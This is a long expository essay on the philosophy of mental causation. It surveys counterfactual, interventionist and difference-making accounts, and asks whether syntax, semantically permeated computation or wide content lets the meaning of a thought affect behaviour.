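Kim wanted to know why such conditionals are true. Kroedel (2019), in *Mental Causation by Counterfactual Dependence*, derives them from the dependence of mental properties on physical ones. In Kroedel's example, someone with a headache reaches for an aspirin:

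1. Necessarily, a person has a headache if and only if they have one of the physical states that can realize a headache.
2. If this person had had none of those states, their hand would not have moved towards the aspirin.
3. So if this person had had no headache, their hand would not have moved towards the aspirin.

The conclusion follows because "no headache" and "none of those states" are true in exactly the same possible situations, so one can replace the other. Premise 2 is usually true, but there are exceptions, such as when an overzealous nurse would have moved a hospital patient's hand anyway. The same reasoning works for a belief, provided the person's physical state determines what the belief is about.

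The reasoning also works for properties that seem irrelevant. Someone holding an aluminium ladder against a power line is electrocuted. The ladder conducts electricity, and it is also opaque. Nobody makes ladders from transparent conductors, so if this ladder had not been opaque, it would presumably not have conducted electricity either, and the person would have survived. Kroedel accepts that the ladder's opacity was a cause of the electrocution, though one with little explanatory relevance. This does little to help a defender of content, because the critic's complaint is that content is like the opacity and syntax is like the conductivity.

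The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same objection using the example of a fire that melts some wax. The fire gives off smoke as reliably as heat, so it can seem that the wax would not have melted without the smoke. The obvious remedy is to imagine removing the smoke while keeping the heat the same.

### Removing one property and keeping the rest

Ernest Sosa applied this test to the mind in 1984. When a loud gunshot kills someone, the loudness is irrelevant to the death, because the same shot fired through a silencer would also have killed them. Sosa argued that, if Davidson is right, it is equally irrelevant that the event in a thirsty person's brain is a desire for a drink, because the same neurological event would still have made their hand reach out if it had not been a desire.

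Šuster (2001), in *Semifactuals and Epiphenomenalism*, explains that LePore and Loewer took Sosa to be adding a fifth condition:

5. There is no property F* of *a* such that, if *a* had been F* and not F, *b* would still have been G.

Gus's decision fails condition 5 if F* is its neural property, but LePore and Loewer replied that the neural property fails too. They also gave the example of a hurricane that floods the streets. The hurricane consists of molecules moving in a certain complex way, but it would still have flooded the streets if they had moved slightly differently. Condition 5 implies that the motion of the molecules was irrelevant to the flood, which is absurd.

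Šuster agrees that condition 5 is too strict, since even a stone's mass fails it: a slightly lighter stone would also have broken the bottle. But he thinks Sosa had a better test in mind, which is to imagine a stone with a very different mass. David Lewis similarly advised that when we suppose an event had not happened, we should not replace it with a barely different one. If we apply this to Gus and take away the neural properties altogether, nothing is left to move his finger. If we take away the mental properties, the neurons are still there. So only the physical properties pass this version of the test. Antony had also denied that the two are symmetrical, but her reason was that Davidson's view leaves open what the decision would have caused without its physical properties, while Šuster's is about how to assess such conditionals.

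Šuster discusses a problem with the revised test. If the mental supervenes on the physical, any event with all the same physical properties would also have to be a decision. The conditional that supposes otherwise is therefore at best trivially true, as in Bennett's test for overdetermination, and we learn nothing about the decision from it. The opposite supposition, that the same decision occurred with slightly different neurons, is possible and supports the view that content has causal effects.

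Šuster answers that we often have to suspend a connection to show that a property is causally idle. On Lewis's theory, we find out that a falling barometer does not cause a storm by imagining a break in the laws that tie the barometer to the air pressure. The comparison helps only if the two connections are of the same kind. We can easily describe a barometer that does not respond to the pressure, such as one with a jammed needle. But if supervenience holds in every possible world, there is nothing comparable to describe in Gus's case. Sosa's test is then unfair to content, but only because Gus's brain state guarantees his decision.

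### Woodward's interventions

Experimenters also have to decide what to hold fixed, and the philosopher James Woodward built a theory of causation on how they do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the basic idea: if C really causes E, then manipulating C in the right way should be a way of changing E. In his 2003 book Woodward stated this in terms of variables, which are quantities or features that can take different values. Put simply,

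X is causally relevant to Y if and only if some possible intervention on X changes Y or its probability while we hold fixed the other variables that are not on a causal path from X to Y.

An intervention on X with respect to Y is a change that meets four requirements. It

- causes X to take some value;
- overrides whatever else normally determines X;
- affects Y only by way of X;
- is statistically independent of every cause of Y that acts by a route that does not go through X.

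Pushing a barometer's needle down by hand is an intervention on the needle, because it overrides the effect of the air pressure on the needle without changing the pressure. The weather does not change, so the needle is not a cause of rain. Similarly, an extractor fan can remove the smoke without changing its source, and the wax still melts, so the smoke does not cause the melting. The person with the ladder could in principle use one made of a transparent conductor and would still be electrocuted, so the ladder's opacity was irrelevant. Woodward's account therefore gives better results in these cases than just asking what would have happened without the property.

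The definition of an intervention itself mentions causes. Baumgartner notes in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism* that Woodward accepts this, because he wants to explain how causation and intervention are related and not to define causation in other terms. Interventions also don't need a human agent, since a gust of wind could push the needle.

The account seems to favour mental causes, because people change one another's beliefs all the time. Suppose researchers give each of a hundred thirsty volunteers a jug of clear liquid. They toss a coin for each volunteer, and say the jug contains water if the coin lands heads and vinegar if it lands tails. The message determines what the volunteer believes, and the coin toss makes the message independent of how thirsty the volunteer is. If many more volunteers drink when told the jug contains water, the belief seems to be causally relevant to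 the drinking. The researchers can find this out without knowing anything about neurons.

In *Epiphenomenalism* (2007), Shapiro and Sober argued from Woodward's account that whether a mental property has physical effects is for science to settle, and that Kim's kind of argument cannot rule out such effects in advance. Baumgartner lists Peter Menzies and Panu Raatikainen among the other philosophers who have appealed to interventions to defend mental causation.

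### Baumgartner's objection

Baumgartner argues that Woodward's definition actually *rules out* the effects that these philosophers hoped to save. Let M be a volunteer's belief that the jug contains water, P the neural property that realizes it, and E the movement of the volunteer's hand towards the jug. The argument runs as follows:

1. M causes E only if there could be an intervention on M with respect to E.
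2. Such an intervention would have to be statistically independent of every cause of E that does not act through M.
3. P causes E, and it does not act through M, because P realizes M and does not cause it.
4. Nothing can change M without also changing P.
5. So there could be no intervention on M with respect to E, and M does not cause E.

The coin toss changed the volunteers' brains at the same time as the belief, and their brains affect their hands, so it was not an intervention on the belief. Leaving P out of the list of variables does not help, because an intervention has to be independent of all such causes, listed or not. Holding P fixed does not help either, since premise 4 implies that M would then stay fixed too.

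Baumgartner's argument, unlike Kim's, has no premise about overdetermination. So someone who answered Kim by saying that M and P can both be sufficient for the movement without coincidence still has to answer Baumgartner.

Baumgartner does not believe the conclusion. He agrees with Shapiro and Sober that philosophers cannot settle such a matter by argument alone, and infers that one of the premises must be wrong. Either Woodward's definition is too strict, or mental properties reduce to physical ones. Gebharter (2024) examines premise 4 instead, which treats supervenience as a relation without exceptions.

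### Should we hold the realizer fixed?

Shapiro and Sober reply that we should hold fixed the common causes of M and E, but not P, the physical basis of M. They think Kim's argument wrongly assumes that M must have an effect on E beyond the effect of P. We could test for an extra effect only by comparing a brain that has both P and M with a brain that has P alone, and no brain could have P without M. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, likewise argues that exclusion arguments rest on mistakes about what should be held fixed.

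We have good reason to treat realizers differently from other variables. Researchers testing whether coffee causes heart disease hold smoking fixed, because coffee drinkers may smoke more, and smoking could then explain the difference in disease. A realizer is not a separate possible cause, as smoking is. Suppose someone heats a sealed can until it bursts. The temperature of the gas consists, on that occasion, in the motion of its molecules, so nobody would test whether the temperature mattered by trying to raise it while keeping every molecule moving exactly as before. If we had to hold that motion fixed, we would have to conclude that the temperature of a gas never causes a can to burst.

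Baltimore (2010), in *Defending the piggyback principle against Shapiro and Sober's empirical approach*, defends the principle that Shapiro and Sober reject. It states that if a supervening property has no causal powers beyond those of its physical basis, it does not cause the effect unless it is identical with that basis. The principle gives a believable result for the can only if the temperature of the gas inside is identical with the motion of its molecules. Kim would probably have accepted that identity, so the example is not decisive against him.

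Baumgartner objects that each way of weakening Woodward's definition has a drawback. One could limit it to cases where interventions are possible, but then it does not cover M and E. Woodward (2008), in *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms*, went further and held that a causal claim is ill-defined if the interventions it requires are impossible for logical, conceptual or perhaps metaphysical reasons. That would make "the belief moved the hand" ill-defined, whereas people who defend mental causes think it is true. One could instead keep the definition general and exempt realizers from what we hold fixed. But then the experiment with the jugs cannot show that the belief has effects, because everyone agrees that P affects the hand and so expects the same result, including those who think that M has no effects.

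This second complaint is right about evidence. No experiment could separate M from P, so science alone cannot decide whether both are causes or only P is. Shapiro and Sober also need a view about what causation is. If it consists in what changes when we intervene, the exemption for realizers is reasonable and the belief counts as a cause. If it consists in producing an effect, as Kim thought, the reply assumes the point at issue. But Baumgartner also assumes that a cause must be able to vary separately from whatever realizes it. The example of the can gives us reason to doubt that, and it does not depend on any view about the mind.

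However, the exemption covers only realizers. Using it against the argument from syntax requires showing that syntax realizes content and does not merely accompany it, as the ladder's conductivity accompanied its opacity. This looks doubtful for wide content. Oscar and his twin have the same neural and syntactic properties but different beliefs, so premise 4 of Baumgartner's argument is false of those beliefs, and the argument no longer applies to them. But this also makes the stricter test possible. When we compare two people with the same internal properties but different contents, their arms move in the same way.

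### One intention and three neural states

Christian List and Peter Menzies proposed a simpler account on which the neural state is sometimes the one that fails. They call a property a difference-maker for an effect if two things are true:

(a) if the property is present, the effect occurs;

(b) if the property is absent, the effect does not occur.

We have to read (a) as covering situations that could easily have arisen as well as the actual one. Otherwise, any property that was present when the effect occurred would satisfy (a).

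Suppose Oscar intends to pick up a glass, and does. Three neural states, N1, N2 and N3, could realize this intention in him, and N1 actually does. If he had no such intention, his arm would stay where it was. Which property makes the difference depends on the other facts:

| Case | If N1 had not occurred | Effect of N2 and N3 | Difference-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | N2 or N3 could easily have occurred | Oscar reaches | The intention, but not N1 |
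| B | Oscar would not have had the intention | Oscar reaches | Both |
| C | N2 or N3 could easily have occurred | Oscar does not reach | N1, but not the intention |

In case A, Oscar reaches whenever he has the intention and not otherwise, so the intention meets both conditions. N1 fails condition (b), because without N1 he might have had N2 and reached anyway. In case C, the intention fails condition (a), because he could easily have had it through N2 and not reached.

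If the intention passes, Oscar reaches in every nearby situation in which he has it. N1 guarantees the intention, so he also reaches in every nearby situation in which he has N1, and N1 meets condition (a). N1 can then fail only on (b), which happens when Oscar might have reached without N1. Since he would not have reached without the intention, N1 fails exactly when N2 or N3 could easily have realized the intention instead. They could have in case A but not in case B, so N1 fails in A and passes in B.

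N1 is sufficient for the reaching in all three cases. According to *Mental Causation and Exclusion*, Menzies rejected Kim's exclusion principle because it does not distinguish being causally sufficient for an effect from causing it. The idea is close to Yablo's proportionality, but here it is an empirical matter whether a mental property and its realizer compete. If the exact firing of Oscar's neurons varies between occasions and he still reaches, he is in case A. In *Causal and Explanatory Autonomy*, Marras and Yli-Vakkuri agree with Menzies and List that their answers, if correct, apply to causes throughout the special sciences.

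Condition (a) can also distinguish the ladder's conductivity from its opacity. If the owner could easily have picked up a wooden ladder, which is opaque but does not conduct, then conductivity meets (a) and opacity does not. But if every ladder in the shed was aluminium, opacity meets (a) as well, because no nearby situation has one property without the other.

The same can happen with content and syntax. Suppose N1, N2 and N3 are all forms of a single mental sentence. Then that sentence's syntax is present in the same nearby situations as the intention, and both are difference-makers. If N3 is instead a different mental sentence with the same content, and Oscar would still have reached, the content is a difference-maker and the syntax of the sentence he actually used is not. This supports Fodor's view that some generalizations hold for everyone who shares a content, however their brains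 encode it. Twin Earth does not count against content on this test, because it could not easily have arisen. But a test that ignores remote situations can also count the opacity of an aluminium ladder as a difference-maker, so a critic can fairly ask what happens when content is present without the syntax, or the syntax without the content.

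## Is computation really blind to meaning?

To ask what Oscar would do if a thought kept its content but changed its syntax, we have to assume that thoughts have a syntax separate from their content. The critic also assumed this in the premise that each step of mental processing happens in virtue of the syntactic properties of symbols. Michael Rescorla thinks this premise is a dogma without good support.

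In his paper on the causal relevance of content, Rescorla starts from Block's discussion and formulates what he considers a particularly troubling version of the worry. He says in *Bayesian Models*, an interview with 3:16, that Fodor and others failed to answer the worry because its premise, that mental processing is purely syntactic, is already very close to its conclusion, that content is irrelevant. He therefore rejects the premise.

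### Reinterpreting a machine and changing a mind

Rescorla relies on Woodward's idea that one thing is causally relevant to another if some intervention on the first changes the second. How we can intervene on a symbol's meaning depends on how the symbol got that meaning. The inference device's "P" means that today is Tuesday only because someone chose to read it that way. Philosophers call this kind of meaning derived intentionality. We can change the meaning just by reading the symbol differently, and the device runs as before, so Rescorla agrees that meaning is causally irrelevant in such a machine.

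Human thoughts, he says, have original intentionality, which means roughly that the thinker helps to generate their content. Oscar's desire is about water partly because of how it works with his other mental states and partly because of his causal dealings with the world. Nobody can turn it into a desire for orange juice by deciding to read it differently. Someone would have to do something to Oscar, such as showing him an advertisement, and this would replace his representation of water with a representation of juice. He would then go to the refrigerator. The argument comes to this:

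1. Content is causally relevant to behaviour if some intervention on content changes behaviour.
2. When a thinker has original intentionality, at least some interventions on content also change which representation the thinker uses.
3. Some of those changes lead the thinker to behave differently.
4. So content is causally relevant to behaviour.

This argument requires only that *some* changes in content make a difference. Turning a thermostat from 5 degrees to 6 on a hot day has no effect, but the thermostat is still relevant to the boiler, because turning it to 30 would start it. Similarly, Rescorla can allow that Oscar and his twin want different things but move in the same way.

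But the advertisement may not be a proper intervention on content. Such an intervention has to affect behaviour only through content, and the advertisement seems to have changed the form of Oscar's representation too. The critic will say that the change in form sent him to the refrigerator. Rescorla has an answer if being about water is part of what makes Oscar's representation the one it is, since it would then have no separate form. We then need to know whether a computer could work with symbols like that.

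### A machine table for meaningful symbols

A Turing machine follows a machine table, which lists what the machine does for each combination of internal state and scanned symbol. Here is part of an imaginary table for Oscar:

| Current state | Symbol scanned | Symbol written | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| choosing | WATER | SINK | walking |
| choosing | JUICE | REFRIGERATOR | walking |

The table does not mention that WATER refers to water or specify what makes a symbol an instance of WATER. Fodor would say that the symbol's shape does, or whatever plays the role of shape in the brain. Rescorla thinks that, in many mental computations, representing water is part of what makes a symbol an instance of WATER. He calls such symbols "semantically permeated". If Oscar's symbols are like this, the table describes steps from one meaningful symbol to another, although no entry in it is about meaning.

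The rule for a change machine is similar. It might be to give four quarters for each dollar bill. The rule doesn't refer to the government, but a piece of paper is a dollar bill only if the government issued it.

In *From Ockham to Turing*, Rescorla argues that Turing's formalism doesn't support the view that computation works on purely formal symbols. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing assumed a finite alphabet of symbols that a machine can write and erase, and said very little about what symbols are. Rescorla seems to be right, but if the formalism is neutral, it doesn't support the view that computation works on semantically permeated symbols either.

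Symbols that differ only in form are a problem for Rescorla. The reader who doesn't know that Twain was Clemens has two mental words for one man, and only one of them causes a trip to the bookshop. If we type symbols, or sort them into kinds, by what they refer to, the two words count as the same symbol, and we can't explain why their effects differ. Susan Schneider rejects semantically permeated symbols partly for this reason. Rescorla replies that we can type symbols by ways of thinking about a thing, such as thinking of the man as Twain or as Clemens. This gives the right number of symbols, but a critic may suspect that these ways of thinking play the same role as syntax under a different name.

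### How psychologists describe seeing

Burge's case for typing mental states by content comes from the psychology of perception. Suppose an object takes up an angle θ of someone's visual field, measured in radians, and their visual system estimates that it is at a distance *D*. For small angles, the object's size *S* is given approximately by

*S* = *D* × θ.

If an object's visual angle is 0.1 radians, its estimated size is 20 centimetres when its estimated distance is 2 metres, and 40 centimetres when its estimated distance is 4 metres. Psychologists explain the size estimate by the distance estimate, and they identify both by the sizes and distances they represent. Burge denies that syntactic descriptions play any significant part in this work. He also thinks that these estimates have wide content, because what they represent depends on causal relations to sizes and distances in the surroundings.

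The philosopher Christopher Peacocke calls this content-involving computation. He argues that we need it to explain how the visual system comes to represent an object as a certain distance away. Part of the explanation is that the system computes distance from the difference between the images in the two eyes. Peacocke thinks that if we described the steps without saying what any state represents, we could not explain why the last state represents a distance.

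Calzavarini and Paternoster (2021), in *The Semantic View of Computation and the Argument from the Cognitive Science*, report Gualtiero Piccinini's objection that an explanation doesn't have to describe causes in the same terms as the thing it explains. Peacocke is right that something has to be said about content. To explain why a change machine's cash box contains five genuine dollars, we also have to mention that people put in genuine bills, but this doesn't show that the machine detected that they were genuine. Likewise, a state's relations to the world might explain why it represents a distance without affecting how the visual system computes it.

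Rescorla's own example comes from Bayesian psychology, which treats perception as a kind of reasoning with probabilities. The visual system has to estimate how fast something is moving from an image that fits several speeds. According to these models, it follows the rule

P(speed | image) ∝ P(image | speed) × P(speed),

where "∝" means "is proportional to" and P(speed), the prior probability, is how likely the system takes that speed to be before it receives the image. The models assume that the system gives slow speeds a high prior, and this explains several illusions in which people misjudge motion.

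Suppose an object must be moving either slowly or fast, and the probability of the image is 0.3 if the object is slow and 0.6 if it is fast (these numbers are made up). If the prior probability of "slow" is 0.8, multiplying each prior by the probability of the image gives 0.24 for slow and 0.12 for fast, so the system judges that the object is probably slow. If we lower that prior to 0.5, the products are 0.15 and 0.30, and the system judges that the object is probably fast. Rescorla reports that real perception also changes in this way, with objects appearing to move faster when researchers manipulate the prior for slow speeds.

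This is better evidence than the story about the advertisement, because the theory predicts which change in content will have which effect. Still, anything that changes the prior presumably changes the brain too. Field suggested assigning the probabilities to formal symbols rather than to hypotheses about speed. As Calzavarini and Paternoster explain, Rescorla replies that nobody has shown that psychology would keep its explanatory successes if we classified mental states this way. But if Field used exactly one formal symbol for each speed, the calculation above would come out the same. He could no longer call the resulting perception an illusion, since an illusion misrepresents the world. That is a real loss to psychology, but it does not show that content affected the calculation.

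### One gate with two jobs

Oron Shagrir has a different reason for thinking that computation depends on content. In *Content, Computation and Externalism*, he supports Burge's claim that changing a system's content may change which computation it performs, using examples of devices that seem to compute more than one function.

We have seen that a gate can count as AND or as OR depending on which voltage stands for 1. The function a device computes can also depend on how we group its physical states. Suppose a device's voltages can be low, medium or high. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If we count low and medium as 0 and high as 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device computes AND. If we count low as 0 and medium and high as 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so it computes OR.

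Shagrir, in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, imagines connecting a gate to a robotic arm in two ways. The gate's output voltage is high when at least one input is high. Two sensors detect pressure on the left and right of the arm's grasping surface. In the first arrangement, high voltages stand for pressure, and in the second, low voltages do:

| Sensors under pressure | First arrangement: inputs → output | Arm | Second arrangement: inputs → output | Arm |
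|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | low, low → low | still | high, high → high | still |
| right only | low, high → high | moves | high, low → high | still |
| left only | high, low → high | moves | low, high → high | still |
| both | high, high → high | moves | low, low → low | moves |

In Shagrir's view, we explain the first arm's movement by saying that the gate computes OR, and the second arm's by saying that it computes AND. The gate is physically the same in both cases, so something outside it must determine which function it computes. Shagrir thinks that what the voltages represent determines the function.

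Egan, who treats content as a gloss on computational theories, answers in her *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the deciding facts are causal. The two arms behave differently because the gate receives different voltages in the two arrangements and responds to them differently. She says the gate's behavior at each voltage fully determines its computation. The external facts might lead us to say that the voltages represent pressure, but this representation does not explain why the arm moves.

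Egan is right that the wiring explains the arms' movements. Someone who knew only how the sensors, gate and motor were connected could fill in the whole table. It is less clear that the wiring settles which function the system computes, because Shagrir points out that the same ambiguity can affect an entire system. We can say that the first arm moves when there is pressure on the left or on the right, which sounds like OR. We can also say that it stays still when there is no pressure on the left and none on the right, which sounds like AND. (Other philosophers try to settle such cases by facts about the system's environment and function, without mentioning content.)

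But those two descriptions of the first arm are equivalent. If content determines which one is correct, then changing the content changes the correct description of the computation but not the arm's movements. Shagrir may have shown that content helps determine what a system computes, but this is not enough to give content any influence on what the system does.

Harbecke and Shagrir base their reply to the sensitivity argument on the same ambiguity, while remaining neutral on exactly how higher-level causes relate to physical ones. But the ambiguity is not enough to establish that content is causally relevant. That also requires a case in which a difference in content makes a difference to behaviour, and the gate is not such a case.

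### Why keep syntax?

Fodor's main reason for keeping syntax is that a mechanism has to be local. Oscar's thought is about water partly because of his past dealings with rivers and taps, but those rivers are not moving his arm now. Whatever moves it must be inside him, so we should be able to describe it without mentioning his history. This is a good reason to want some local description, but neuroscientists already provide one. Fodor also has to show that we need a formal description that is more abstract than the neural one and still does not mention content.

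One argument for such a description is that it covers more cases. In David Marr's theory of vision, an early stage of processing finds places where brightness changes sharply. It does this by computing

∇²(*G* ∗ *I*),

where *I* is the brightness at each point of the image, "*G* ∗" blurs the image slightly, and ∇² measures how the brightness curves around each point. Calzavarini and Paternoster report Egan's observation that the same operation could also process sound. The states would then represent something else, but the mathematics would be the same.

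Rescorla replies that a more general description is not always a better explanation. Ecologists use the Lotka-Volterra equations to describe how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall. The same equations describe some chemical systems, but knowing this does not help ecologists explain what happens to the animals. Rescorla accepts that syntactic descriptions are useful to computer engineers, because they provide a plan for building a machine without specifying its materials or its relations to the world. Psychologists are trying to explain minds that already exist, so he thinks they have less use for such a plan.

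Calzavarini and Paternoster defend a middle position, that cognitive science supports typing mental computations by content in addition to formal properties, but not in place of them. Rescorla himself allows that a formal description may be better for some insects, which navigate by keeping track of their own movements. Wherever psychologists need a formal description, the critic has a formal property to hold fixed while varying the content. Rescorla can then no longer reply, as he does about the advertisement, that the representation has no form apart from its meaning.

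### Does typing symbols by content give content any work to do?

If Rescorla is right that Oscar's symbol WATER is partly defined by what it represents, then Twin Oscar has a different symbol, which represents XYZ, and a different machine table describes him. But he still goes through the same movements as Oscar. Typing symbols in this way adds a difference to our descriptions of the twins without identifying any new difference in what they do.

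The change machine's rule is about genuine dollar bills, but like the vending machine, it would accept a perfect forgery. Even if we said that the machine was then no longer following this rule, it would be no better at detecting forgeries.

So classifying symbols by content does not by itself give content a causal role. Evidence for content's causal relevance has to come from elsewhere, such as people who act alike because they share a desire that their brains encode in different forms. A description in terms of content may still be correct, and it need not compete with a causal one. Miłkowski (2017), in *The False Dichotomy Between Causal Realization and Semantic Computation*, argues that one can accept both semantic computation and a causal account of computation.

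Rescorla's proposal weakens the critic's argument, because if perception has no formal syntax, syntax can't drive its steps. The critic could say that neural properties drive them instead, but the argument would then be close to Kim's and would count against every higher-level property having causal effects, not just content. Wide content would still face its own difficulty, because no brain state guarantees it.

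## Can content that depends on the outside world make a difference inside the head?

Fodor's point that a mechanism has to be local can be turned against wide content. Many philosophers have concluded that whatever content a belief gets from outside the thinker cannot help to move the thinker's body. Their locality argument runs as follows:

1. Whatever makes a thinker's body move acts through the thinker's internal state at the time.
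2. Two thinkers can share an internal state while their thoughts have different wide contents, as Oscar and his twin do.
3. So once the internal state is in place, its wide content adds nothing to what moves the body.

In *It Is What You Think*, Lalor (1997) reports that Colin McGinn supports the first premise by arguing that thoughts affect behaviour only through the body's machinery for movement, which needs no way of responding to the distant things the thoughts are about.

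Even if the argument is right, people's surroundings can greatly affect what they do. According to *Individualism, Causal Powers, Explanation*, Stich held that a person's history and environment matter to psychology only so far as they influence the person's internal physical states. If Oscar's river dried up, he would go elsewhere for water, but only because seeing the riverbed had changed something in his brain.

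Dretske compared people to vending machines. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Gus puts a quarter in a machine. The coin is a quarter because a United States mint produced it, but the machine responds only to features such as its size and weight, so a good forgery would work just as well. If people's brains work in the same way, the fact that a thought is about water has no more effect on the arm's movement than the coin's origin has on the machine.

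This argument does not depend on syntax. Even if Rescorla is right that perception has no formal syntax, the perceptual system is still inside the head.

### Narrow content and "narrow value"

The locality argument does not apply to narrow content, because internal duplicates share it. In 1991, before he gave up the notion, Fodor argued that psychology should classify mental states by their narrow content. He reasoned that sciences classify things by their causal powers, that psychology classifies mental states by content, and that a difference in wide content is not a difference in causal powers.

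The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the suspicion that narrow content may be only the thinker's internal state under a new name. Suppose someone worries that a quarter's value has no effect on a vending machine, and a philosopher replies that the quarter and a perfect counterfeit share a "narrow value", which depends only on their physical make-up and so does affect the machine. This narrow value would not be much like value, and seems to be just the coin's physical make-up relabeled.

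The charge is fair if narrow content is just whatever duplicates have in common. It is less fair to Crane and Segal, because the thought they say the twins share can be true or false, and so has content in the ordinary sense. But Crane and Segal have to reject the usual view that the twins' thoughts differ in content, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* reports that it is controversial whether narrow content exists.

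Restricting content to what is inside the head also doesn't answer the argument from syntax. Figdor (2008), in *Semantic Externalism and the Mechanics of Thought*, points out that if mental processes are sensitive to syntax and not to meaning, this counts against such narrow content as much as against wide content, which depends on the outside world.

### Internal stand-ins

Another reply accepts that an internal property causes the movement. Tim Crane and Hugh Mellor noted that whenever we explain a movement by wide content, some internal property, such as a neural or syntactic one, could have produced it. Some philosophers think this supports a causal role for content, because the internal property and the content go together in normal surroundings.

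PhilPapers' *externalism and mental causation* describes someone who puts a bucket over a fire because they believe the water in it is frozen. If they had believed the water was steaming hot, they presumably wouldn't have done so. This is true even if the belief's content is wide, meaning that it depends on the outside world, because a person who believed the water was hot would also have been in a different internal state. Laws about wide content can hold for the same reason, as Fodor argued in *The Elm and the Expert*.

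But if Gus's coin had not been a quarter, it would probably have been a dime or a nickel, and the machine would have rejected it, even though the machine does not respond to where a coin comes from. The internal stand-ins explain why predictions based on wide content are so reliable, but they leave open whether the content has any effect.

### Moving an arm and reaching for water

Several philosophers have defended wide content by arguing that it matters to one feature of behaviour and not to another, just as the paperweight's mass mattered to the depth of the dent and not to its outline. When Oscar reaches for his glass, his neural properties account for his arm's forward movement. The content of his thoughts accounts for the movement's being an attempt to get *water*, since it would not be one if thoughts about water had not caused it. Twin Oscar's arm moves in the same way, but he is trying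 to get XYZ.

If this works, it also answers Kim, because the neural property and the content are responsible for different things, so they need not compete. Philosophers call behaviour described this way "broad", because whether someone is reaching for water depends on more than how their body moves.

In *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, Yablo agrees that the twins do different things under such descriptions, but does not want to rest the defence of content on this. The twins also share a behaviour, reaching out, and Yablo wants content to be relevant to that too.

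Another reason for doubt is that the twins' reaches may differ only because we classify reaches by the thoughts behind them. Burns can differ in the same way. A burn counts as a sunburn only if the sun caused it, so if an ultraviolet lamp damaged someone's skin in exactly the same way, the result would not be a sunburn. The two burns differ only because we classify burns by their causes, and it would be odd to conclude that the sun has a special power over skin that the lamp lacks.

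### Fodor's "no conceptual connection" condition

Fodor turned this doubt into a test in the 1991 paper, and Baker (1994), in *Content and Context*, sets it out. Suppose that two causes differ because one has property F₁ and the other has F₂, and that as a result their effects differ because one has G₁ and the other has G₂. According to Fodor, the difference between F₁ and F₂ is a difference in causal power only if

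it is not a conceptual truth that causes that differ in having F₁ or F₂ have effects that differ in having G₁ or G₂.

Let F₁ and F₂ be the properties of being a thought about water and being a thought about XYZ, and let G₁ and G₂ be the properties of being a reach for water and being a reach for XYZ. Anyone who understands these descriptions can work out that if one thought has F₁ and another has F₂, the first will lead to a reach with G₁ and the second to a reach with G₂. So wide content fails the test.

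Stich noticed that changing the description can hide the conceptual connection. Suppose water is the president's favourite drink. It is not a conceptual truth that thoughts about the president's favourite drink lead people to reach for water, but this is the same connection in different words. Fodor added a clause to exclude such cases and gave an example of a real causal connection. If thinking about topology gives someone headaches, that is a discovery about the person, who might have thought about topology without any pain.

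*Causal powers and conceptual connections* (1992) argues that Fodor interpreted the condition inconsistently, and that no consistent interpretation gives the results he wanted. Baker instead objects by giving a case in which wide content meets the condition.

In English, "jade" covers two similar green stones, jadeite and nephrite. Baker imagines another community where the same-sounding word covers only jadeite. Ann lives in the English-speaking community and Beth in the other. They are internal duplicates, and neither knows that there are two kinds of stone. Each appears on a quiz show in her own community, where the host shows her a piece of nephrite and asks what it is. Both say "The stone is jade," but only Ann is right, so she wins and Beth loses.

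The women's vocal cords moved the same way, but their beliefs had different truth conditions and their answers had different results. Ann's audience cheered, and she could afford to retire. Ann's belief would have won her nothing outside a quiz show, so no conceptual truth connects its content with winning. The difference in content therefore passes Fodor's test.

It is less clear that Ann's belief won her the prize. The way her community uses "jade" determines both what she believes and which answers the judges accept. If Beth had been in Ann's studio, she would have made the same sounds and the audience would have cheered for her. Baker replies that Beth's answer would still have been wrong, even if nobody noticed. Baker also imagines an international contest where translators work out what each contestant means, so that Beth would lose wherever she stood. In that contest, what the women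 mean does affect who gets the prize, but only through translators who know which language each woman speaks. That effect comes after she has spoken, so it doesn't change how her mouth moves.

### Planets and hearts

Baker also argues that Fodor's objection to wide content would rule out properties that he accepted. Fodor agreed that sciences often classify things by their relations. For instance, a rock is a planet only if it orbits a star, so two identical rocks could differ in whether they are planets. Baker finds three claims in Fodor's work:

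- Things that differ in causal powers differ in their internal structure.
- A planet and a rock that is not a planet differ in causal powers.
- A planet and a rock that is not a planet can have the same internal structure.

They cannot all be true, because the first two imply that a planet and any other rock must differ in structure. Baker would give up the claim that causal powers depend only on internal structure, which would leave no general reason to deny that wide content has causal powers.

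However, being a planet involves a force acting on the rock now. If the star vanished, the planet would soon leave its orbit, whereas Oscar's arm would keep moving toward his glass even if every river he had ever seen vanished while he was reaching. So someone could accept that relations like a planet's to its star make a causal difference and still deny that the relations behind wide content make a difference to movement.

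Another of Fodor's reasons for wanting psychology to classify states narrowly was that neural mechanisms implement psychological laws. Baker credits Burge with the reply that neural properties still don't determine which psychological kinds there are. Physiologists classify an organ as a heart because its function is to pump blood. An organ with the same structure whose function was to pump waste in some other animal would not be a heart, even though the same sort of muscle contraction would drive both. Baker's own example is a cash machine. The same mechanism that gives a customer money could instead print slips telling a manager which employees to lay off.

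This is a good answer to the demand that psychology use only narrow kinds, but not to the locality argument, because the organ's contractions push the fluid along whatever the organ's function is. Burge and others also hold that a causally relevant property is simply one that figures in our best causal explanations, and psychologists routinely cite wide content in theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that this addresses at most *whether* content is causally relevant. People troubled by the locality argument want to know *how* it could be.

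### Could the brain's own structure depend on the surroundings?

Figdor questions an assumption that both sides usually make, that neural structure depends only on what is inside the head. On the computational theory, a symbol's syntax has effects because it depends on neural structure. Philosophers who make the assumption infer that wide content cannot depend on neural structure in the same way.

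Figdor argues that science gives us no good reason for this assumption. Neuroscientists identify brain areas partly by what they do, as with the visual cortex or an area that responds selectively to faces, and they describe many of these functions by mentioning things in the environment. If neural structures are themselves defined partly by the thinker's surroundings, wide content might depend on those structures, and would then be as capable of having effects as syntax is.

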